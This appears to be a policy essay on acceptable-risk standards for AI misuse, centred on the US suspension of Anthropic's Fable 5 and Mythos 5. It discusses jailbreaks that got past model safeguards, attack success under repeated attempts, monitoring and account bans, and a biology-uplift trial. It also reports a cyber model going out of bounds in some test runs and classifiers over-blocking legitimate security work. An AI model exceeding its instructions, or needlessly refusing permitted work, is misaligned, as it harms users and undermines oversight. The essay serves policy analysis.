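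Vetting establishes who someone is and what they have promised, but it cannot ensure that an exploit written for a legitimate test stays with the tester. The risk of compromised accounts also grows with membership. If criminals gained access to 1 account in 1,000 each year, a programme with 200 accounts would average one breach every five years, and a programme with 5,000 would average five a year. Daybreak has "thousands" of members, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer that widens access therefore needs stricter account security to keep the total risk from rising.

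Even honest users can do damage if a model with fewer safeguards exceeds its instructions. In tests without OpenAI's usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber still went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Restricting access can also harm the defenders it excludes. The R Street Institute complains that both Glasswing and OpenAI's early programme favoured large, well-known companies. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the refusals removed. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidy should help with the price, but a small hospital may also lack staff who can check and fix the flaws the model finds.

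How much an organisation loses by being outside every early-access programme depends largely on whose software it runs. A hospital in that position still gets the Firefox patches that Mozilla wrote with early access, but it gets nothing for an old records system that no programme member uses or maintains. Moonshot argues for open weights on this basis, because they let any organisation search its own neglected software. An open-weight model may be the best tool available to an organisation that no developer has chosen, but attackers can download it on the same day.

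## How reliable safeguards must be

When a developer offers a powerful model to the public, its safeguards have to stop the attackers that vetting users would have kept out, and those safeguards sometimes fail. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models over one reported failure. Neither the government nor the company had said beforehand how much failure was acceptable.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

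Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The US government had approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

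Claims of jailbreaks followed almost immediately. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already bypassed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher behind one early claim had only overcome the model's own refusals, and that separate classifiers still guarded against the most dangerous requests. People were already using "jailbreak" for quite different kinds of failure.

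The claim that mattered came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration on 11 June, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico. An unnamed White House official said the National Security Agency had reviewed the findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability.

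Accounts differ on what happened the next day. A senior official said the government spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate, while a person familiar with the company's position said Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

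The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but gave no specific basis for this, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that their evidence was unclear, and that Anthropic said nobody at the White House had raised the subject with it.

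The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds for it: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Neither ground had been used this way before. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. However the courts rule, both grounds concern who might obtain a technology, and neither sets a standard for how well its safeguards must work.

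Anthropic disputed the danger more than the facts. In later tests, it found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she agreed that the requests were defensive and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting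 Anthropic's position.

Her argument shows that the behaviour is useful, but a list of flaws in somebody else's software is also useful to an attacker. The comparison with other models is better evidence that the added risk was small. But it came from the company whose product was at stake, and the National Security Agency's reasoning was not public, so outsiders could not compare the two assessments.

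On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That order makes sense if the government's main concern was who would use the model.

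The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports three conditions from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

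Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the new safeguards and those in place when the government intervened to be extraordinarily strong. None of the reported conditions specifies how low a failure rate would have avoided the suspension, or how high a rate would lead to another.

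### Why "no jailbreaks" cannot be the standard

Anthropic argued that the government would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers if it recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Better safeguards help, but persistence can cancel the gain:

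| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Measured rates are similar to those in the top row, or worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 99% for Gemini 4 Neon.

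Real attempts are not independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt that a classifier always blocks, but one who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the table suggests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests, which points towards the second case.

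A regulator could not verify that a model had no jailbreaks. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. To be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent tests without a failure.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

A developer might instead have to show that no one has found a universal jailbreak. This is a better standard because serious attacks usually need several kinds of help. If an attack needs five kinds, and finding a narrow jailbreak for each takes 100 attempts on average, the attacker will need about 500 attempts in all. A universal jailbreak would provide all five kinds of help, and anyone the attacker shared it with could use it without searching for their own.

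But the phrase describes the result of a search, so its meaning depends on how hard people looked and what they would have counted as a universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* defines one as a jailbreak that works consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Under that definition, it is unclear whether a prompt that unlocked half of those queries half the time would qualify.

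The article also reports universal jailbreaks in some of the most advanced models, including one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Anthropic expects that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. A model could therefore meet the standard at release and fail it a month later, so the standard would also have to state how quickly the developer must respond and when it must withdraw the model.

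A safeguard's reliability can be stated as the price of defeating it, which makes the search effort explicit. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A regulator could compare that price with what criminals stand to gain, although it would fall to almost nothing once somebody published the method.

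### Monitoring and account bans

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account has only about a 10% chance of success. With ten accounts, the chance returns to 63%. Bans therefore work much better when accounts are hard to replace, for instance because the developer checks identities.

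Monitoring can also stop an attacker who has already got through. Suppose the attacker needs 20 more answers from the model to complete an attack, and monitors have a 10% chance of catching each request in time. The attacker would receive all 20 answers only about 12% of the time. Since the chance of getting through in the first place is 63%, the overall chance of completing the attack is about 8%. Monitoring gives no protection if a single answer is enough to do the damage.

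Anthropic relies on both kinds of defence. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to achieve, and it requires customers to let it retain their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a change it says has hurt it with customers. Fixing jailbreaks quickly also matters. If users of a shared jailbreak obtain 1,000 harmful answers a day, fixing it in one day instead of 30 prevents 29,000 harmful answers.

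With open weights, none of these defences is available, so an attacker can make the hundredth attempt, or the ten-thousandth, without anyone noticing.

### Why severity matters more than the count

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure causes. Suppose one model's safeguards fail 1,000 times a year, and each failure adds $1,000 to the damage from attacks. Another model's safeguards fail only twice a year, but each failure makes possible an attack that causes $50 million of damage. The first model's failures cause $1 million of damage a year and the second's cause $100 million, so a regulator that ranked the two by failure rate would restrict the less harmful model.

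The Fable 5 dispute was largely about severity. Public reports, as summarised by Mayer Brown, described a bypass that gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic's view was that the bypass had allowed an ordinary task that its safeguards blocked because they were deliberately cautious. Both accounts are compatible with a safeguard having failed, but they differ completely on whether the failure mattered.

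In July Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, drafted with its Glasswing partners, to give companies and governments a common way to describe such failures. It has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four measures, two about what the attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm:

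| Measure | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | For how many different targets or tasks does it work? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. A capability gain of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy or well known the method is.

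Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. An official who believed that the finding unlocked the abilities of Mythos would have rated it much higher. Although the scale would not have ended that argument, it would have narrowed it to whether other available models could do the same things, which testers could check.

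The scale does not set a level that should stop a release. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it names no level at which it would hold back or withdraw a model. The scale also does not measure the combined severity of several jailbreaks. Ten methods at CJS-2 might be worse than one at CJS-3, and either would do more damage in a model with 100 million users than in one with 1,000.

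The baseline also moves when rivals release equally capable models, so a jailbreak's rating can fall from CJS-4 to CJS-0 without any change to the model itself. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which repair to make first, but if used as a condition of release, it would be open to the same ratchet objection as other tests of marginal risk.

The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a similar system for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four measures, each scored from zero to three, and capability gain again limits the overall rating. A jailbreak gets the top score for breadth if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, a more precise criterion than "universal". The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

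Turning either scale into a limit on residual risk would require attaching a frequency or a deadline to each level, much as the F-N curve attaches a frequency to each number of deaths. For example, a regulator might tolerate any number of CJS-1 jailbreaks but require a developer to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak within a day or suspend the affected function.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Developers can make safeguards more reliable by blocking more requests, but most of the extra requests they block will be harmless. Take an invented million requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are malicious:

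| Classifier setting | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 49,950 |
| Strict (catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 15%) | 999 | 149,850 |

The strict setting stops nine more malicious requests and blocks 99,900 more legitimate ones, or 11,100 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $5 of someone's time, the strict setting costs about $55,500 for every extra malicious request it stops. That is worth paying if such a request typically leads to an attack that does $50 million in damage, but not if it yields only what any other model would have provided. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the severity of the harm, which can justify either a stricter or a looser setting.

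For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. It blocks exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and other tasks that it acknowledges are part of security professionals' daily work. It also blocks a large fraction of requests it considers low-risk. The classifier it added to end the suspension flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

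Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users often get a weaker answer instead of none. It plans to keep blocking high-risk professional work until it can better ensure that only users it trusts have access. Vetted access can spare established security teams most of the inconvenience, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may never apply for it.

A public standard that counted only harmful answers would encourage developers to build models that refuse almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under common jailbreak methods. A combined score can still obscure which error a model makes, so a regulator would need to see the rate of each error separately.

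Developers can also narrow a margin that proves too wide. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that make the biology classifier trigger on far fewer harmless requests than at launch. A government that suspends a model cannot make such fine adjustments. The June order blocked every legitimate request to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order showed users in allied countries that they could lose a leading model overnight.

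## Biological and chemical capabilities

A general-purpose AI model that can find software flaws may also be able to help someone make a dangerous virus or poison. The risks of cyberattacks differ from those of biological and chemical attacks in ways that affect how strict a standard should be and how to tell whether a model meets it, even though California applies the same harm threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion to all of them, which suggests that one standard might work.

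### How biological attacks differ from cyberattacks

The largest difference is in the worst case. In a podcast by RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes a defence strategy for events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts, so such an event would kill 70 million or more. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million, so the scenario has a natural precedent. A harm line at 50 deaths puts an event of that size in the same category as one a million times smaller. Extending HSE's limit of 0.01 divided by N to that scale would allow 70 million deaths about once in 7 billion years, a rate nobody could verify.

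The worst chemical attack would have fewer victims than the worst biological attack, because a poison does not spread from person to person. The number of victims depends on how much poison an attacker can make and release.

A company can often restore a hacked system from backups, though it cannot recover stolen secrets, whereas an outbreak can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead to patch their software. Vaccines, stockpiles of equipment and resilient infrastructure take much longer. Their estimate for software is probably too optimistic, given the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws. Still, a software maker can start repairs on the day it gets a model, while nobody can vaccinate a population against a virus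 that does not exist yet. A three-month head start would therefore help defenders much less against a new pathogen than against software flaws.

Fewer people could carry out a biological attack than an AI-assisted cyberattack, at least for now. A cyberattack can be cheap to run, but someone with a design for a virus still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Governments can therefore also stop a biological attack at points the AI developer does not control, such as the sale of synthesised DNA.

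Analysts can correct their estimates of cyber risk using records of real attacks, but there are almost no such records for biological attacks. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that biological and chemical terrorism are more uncertain than cyberattacks because there have been no major AI-assisted incidents and less research is public. He does mention a case in India in which attackers consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, because four years without one would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as three every four years.

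Safeguards also affect legitimate users differently in biology than in cybersecurity. Casper points out that a model able to help with ordinary virology experiments can probably help with harmful ones too. But a cancer laboratory rarely needs to know how to make a virus more contagious, whereas most software teams need to look for the same flaws as an attacker. Developers can probably block more requests in biology with less disruption to legitimate work, and most of the people affected would be those who study infectious diseases.

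### How much AI helps in the laboratory

The number of people who could make a biological weapon depends partly on how well AI can replace training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public controlled trial of this in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

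Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with AI) to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing and had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

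These results give reason to doubt written tests, on which leading models had outscored experts. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants wrong answers that a novice could not recognise, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this interpretation is right, practical skill remains a strong barrier, and a company that judges a model's danger by its test scores will overestimate the danger.

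But the trial was too small to settle the matter. Experts had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real novice would face further obstacles.

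Trained biologists are a concern as well as novices, because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in the autumn. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the disclosure does not establish how much the model helped.

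### The dispute over escaped viruses

Governments have already set rules for dual-use biological knowledge. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The pause may have affected about 18 projects. Scientists then argued over how likely such a virus was to escape and cause a pandemic.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated that each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They multiplied the rate of accidental infections in US records (4 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory) by an assumed 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread worldwide. They estimated that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60%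 of those infected, causing between 20 million and 1.6 billion deaths.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the original article's upper figure of 1.4 million, which is still often quoted. Even at the highest estimated probability, about 999 of every 1,000 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic, so the expected deaths come entirely from a rare catastrophe.

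The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, who declared that he worked in this field, began with the same infection records and adjusted them for the precautions at his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every adjustment in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015):

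| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 4 recorded infections involved a virus | 4 | Laboratories underreport infections, and viral ones had occurred abroad |
| Only 10 people can enter his laboratory, compared with 34 in the average US one | 3.4 | People with access may spend little time there |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
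| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | Many infections in the records happened despite vaccination |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The records already reflect prompt treatment too |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, if staff notice the infection in time |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | The figure is arbitrary, and staff must notice the exposure |
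| The virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 | The experiments were meant to help predict spread in people |

Together these assumptions lower the estimate by a factor of about 40 million. The three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be about once in 330,000 years.

Both factors of 100 also depend largely on someone noticing the accident. If 1 infection in 100 went unnoticed and neither protection then worked, the two together would reduce the risk about 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was safe. Even the best equipment in that laboratory could not protect people in the one that received the material.

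If a regulator had allowed each laboratory to start a pandemic at most once in a million years, the research would have exceeded the limit by a factor of at least 100 on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. On Fouchier's, it would have met the limit by a factor of more than 30,000. Whether the research passed would have depended on whose estimate the regulator used, and hardly at all on the exact limit. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later assessment by the company Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such US research at 0.002% to 0.1%, a fifty-fold range.

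An AI developer could produce an equally tiny number by multiplying the supposed effects of refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A numerical limit on AI risk would therefore also need rules for how to estimate that risk. The regulator could count only measured reductions and require tests of the safeguards together rather than one by one. It could also assign the calculation to people with no stake in the release, as Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted for pathogens. Even with these rules, the risk of AI misuse would be harder to estimate than the risk of laboratory accidents, for which there is a record of past infections.

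### Criteria without a number

The review system that followed the pause set no numerical limit on risk. The *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Projects had to meet all eight criteria, including that the benefits to society justified the risks and that no equally effective and safer method was available.

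HHS reviewed only four projects under this framework. It accepted two with changes and rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two as proposed. The weak point was deciding which projects needed review, which depended on what funders could reasonably anticipate. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found this test open to subjective and inconsistent interpretation, so HHS could not be sure it saw every relevant proposal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

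A 2024 policy combined the pandemic-pathogen review with older rules on dual-use research. Its guidance, in a copy from Texas Tech University, still used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to separate ordinary antiviral research from work that needed review. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind and called for a replacement policy.

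The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Research that merely could produce such an outcome needs a review by an independent body. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's.

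The 2017 framework lists nearly the same seven outcomes, but as reasons for extra care in review. The government moved from extra care to prohibition without publishing a new risk estimate in the policy, so it mainly changed its judgment of what was tolerable. Much still depends on how the policy's terms are interpreted. Serious consequences could include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and a "potential" outcome is one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were broad enough to impede responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

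The new policy addresses the auditors' concern about projects that never reach review. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls within the policy's definitions, and each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that work falls outside them. An AI regulator could similarly audit companies' claims that their models fall below a capability threshold.

However, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions begin when a federally funded proposal includes plans to make such an agent. The policy therefore leaves most control over AI-assisted design to the companies that release the models.

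### Panjabi's triggers for action

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, proposes deciding in advance which events should prompt action. In 2023 his team learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. It checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and did not alert the president. Agreeing on the sign in advance prevented an unnecessary escalation and would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

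Panjabi's October 2026 proposal has three triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated genetic sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
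| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

The triggers concern what people can do in a laboratory, so a model would not meet one just by answering a dangerous question. But some of the actions are needed to detect the triggers, so governments would have to introduce those now. Without tracing, for example, a DNA supplier may not know that AI generated a sequence.

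The third trigger also does not quantify "substantially", so it is unclear whether Hong and colleagues' estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement would qualify. A regulator could set the threshold at novices with AI completing a set workflow twice as often as those without it, but a trial large enough to detect that difference might finish after the models had changed. Measuring novices' progress through intermediate steps would give an earlier but less certain warning.

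### Which terms cyber and biology can share

A single standard could use the same procedure for biological and chemical risks. The developer would have to justify the remaining risk, let independent testers examine the model with its safeguards off, and show evidence for every risk reduction it claims. Triggers agreed in advance would also work for both.

Contagious agents and chemical weapons need different limits. For contagious agents, a regulator would need several levels of severity above 50 deaths, with a much lower permitted probability at each. It would also need to rely more on laboratory trials and expert judgment, because it cannot wait for a record of attacks. Chemical weapons could use the lower levels of severity, but would need their own tests of how much a model helps an attacker.

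Rules for trusted access would also differ from those in cybersecurity. A security researcher can show that a client has authorised an attack on its own network. But a virologist cannot get consent from everyone an escaped virus might infect, so vetting should also cover the laboratory and its safety reviews.

Standards for biological and hacking capabilities should differ most for models with open weights. A hacking capability becomes less dangerous as people patch the flaws it can find, so a regulator might allow publication after a delay. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would stay dangerous until vaccines, screening and other defences caught up, and a fixed delay would not ensure that those defences were ready.

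## Who should set the acceptable level

A standard for AI risk involves three tasks that people often discuss as one. Choosing the acceptable level is a value judgment about how much danger people should live with, and for what benefit. Measuring a model against that level is technical work. Enforcing the level requires the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model that fails. Different bodies can do these tasks, just as a town council can set a speed limit, an engineer can calibrate the camera, and a court can fine the driver.

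Chauncey Starr, the engineer who compared the risks people accept from driving and flying, thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks but not decide which ones are acceptable, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations now also decide how much risk is acceptable. They write mainly about military AI, but the same is true of most releases in 2026.

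A voluntary accord from September still leaves each company that signed it to decide how much risk is acceptable. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, but the accord does not specify how much risk they may leave.

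Four cases show how differently the tasks can fall:

| Case | Who chose the level | Who measured the risk | Who could enforce the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| British chemical sites | HSE, following ministers' judgment on Canvey Island | Site operators, checked by inspectors | HSE |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI and outside testers | OpenAI |
| September accord | Each company | The company and its auditor | The company's board |
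| Suspension of Fable 5 | Nobody, publicly | Amazon and the National Security Agency | The Commerce Department |

Setting the limit overlaps with estimating the risk. In the dispute over escaped viruses, the choice of estimate mattered far more than the choice of limit, so whoever controlled the estimate would in effect have set the level. Koessler and colleagues say that any threshold rests on value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and how to treat uncertainty. A body that sets a limit therefore also has to say which estimate to compare with it. A model might meet the limit on the analysts' middle estimate but exceed it on a cautious one that they think has only a 1 in 20 chance of being too low.

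### The case for public authority

Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Just Security argues that democratic societies should not have to depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders. Both positions rest on the premises that outsiders bear much of the harm, that developers profit from release, and that only a body that answers to the public may impose such a risk on it.

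Few people dispute that outsiders bear much of the harm. Slattery, of the research group MIT FutureTech, makes this point in *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* and adds that the public and users have little power to reduce the harm. But outsiders also lose when a developer withholds a model that would have helped repair their software. The decision-maker should therefore have to answer both for releasing harmful models and for withholding useful ones, which doesn't mean always being stricter than the developer.

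Commercial interest does not determine every release decision. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when no law required it to, and OpenAI delayed Astra. But commercial interest does create a conflict of interest, even for people acting in good faith, and competition makes the conflict worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, noted that Anthropic's policy at the time let it consider lowering its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

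Governments have their own conflicts of interest, so moving the decision from a company to a ministry would not remove the problem. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's new task force on AI, described its goal as making sure "that we continue to win" and do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A government that wants its companies to beat China's may accept more risk than its citizens would.

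The premise about accountability is too strong if it covers every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking anyone's permission, but they must follow speed limits and licensing rules that a public body set. They may not drive 60 miles an hour past a school just because they think it is safe enough. The case for a public rule is at least as strong for a risk that could kill many people or shut down hospitals.

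Government involvement alone does not ensure accountability, because voters cannot judge a threshold they are not allowed to see. The classified US threshold therefore satisfies the accountability premise only weakly. Together, the premises support a public body that chooses the level openly and can be made to defend it. It does not follow that the same body should test the models or pick their users.

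### What developers can say in reply

Developers know their own models best. They see how people use the models, which safeguards fail and what a fix would cost, and they can change a classifier in a day. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in under three months, while the British government was more than 90 days late in clarifying risk terms that its nuclear industry had used for decades. If a regulator had to approve a new rule for each model, each rule would arrive after the next model had been released.

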